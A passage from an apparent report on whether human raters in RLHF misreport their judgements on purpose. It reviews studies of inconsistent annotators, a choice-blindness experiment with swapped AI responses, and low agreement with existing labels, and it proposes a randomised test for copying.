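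| Participants in *Collective Constitutional AI* | Others' statements; display of votes not stated | The behaviour of a chatbot | Very little alone, more as a faction | Hardly, for a single statement | Yes |

Reviewers come closest to meeting all five conditions, but the misreport that benefits them is approving labels without checking them. An organised group in a public ranking has the clearest reason to try to change the result. Contractors who work separately have the least opportunity to exploit earlier judgements, and developers can easily keep that opportunity small.

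### What researchers have measured

No published study appears to have measured how often later raters in RLHF misreport strategically. The closest studies measure other problems that could easily be mistaken for strategic misreporting.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many raters have no settled opinion and form one during the task from whatever cues it provides. When they removed the least consistent annotators from existing data, the majority's view of whether a response was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Inconsistent raters shifted these results enough that a developer might suspect a manipulation campaign. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* raises the possibility that a rater's judgements also change with her state during a session.

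Asking raters to explain their choices may not show whether those choices were honest. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), 50 people compared pairs of AI responses and then justified their choices. In 200 cases, the researchers secretly showed a participant the response she had rejected and told her that she had chosen it. Participants noticed only 9% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. They could no longer see the two responses side by side, which made the swaps harder to spot. Still, if people accept choices they never made, a rater's standing by a label is weak evidence that it was her honest judgement.

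The same participants agreed with the existing labels in a widely used RLHF dataset only 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. With so much ordinary disagreement, a developer cannot find strategic raters by looking for labels that differ from everyone else's.

A developer could learn more by randomly showing earlier labels for some items and hiding them for others. If all five raters agree on 25% of the items with hidden labels and 40% of those with visible labels, about 150 items in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. Including items with known answers would show whether the extra agreement made the labels more accurate. To find out whether raters were copying for money, the developer would also have to vary the pay, as Hung and Plott did.
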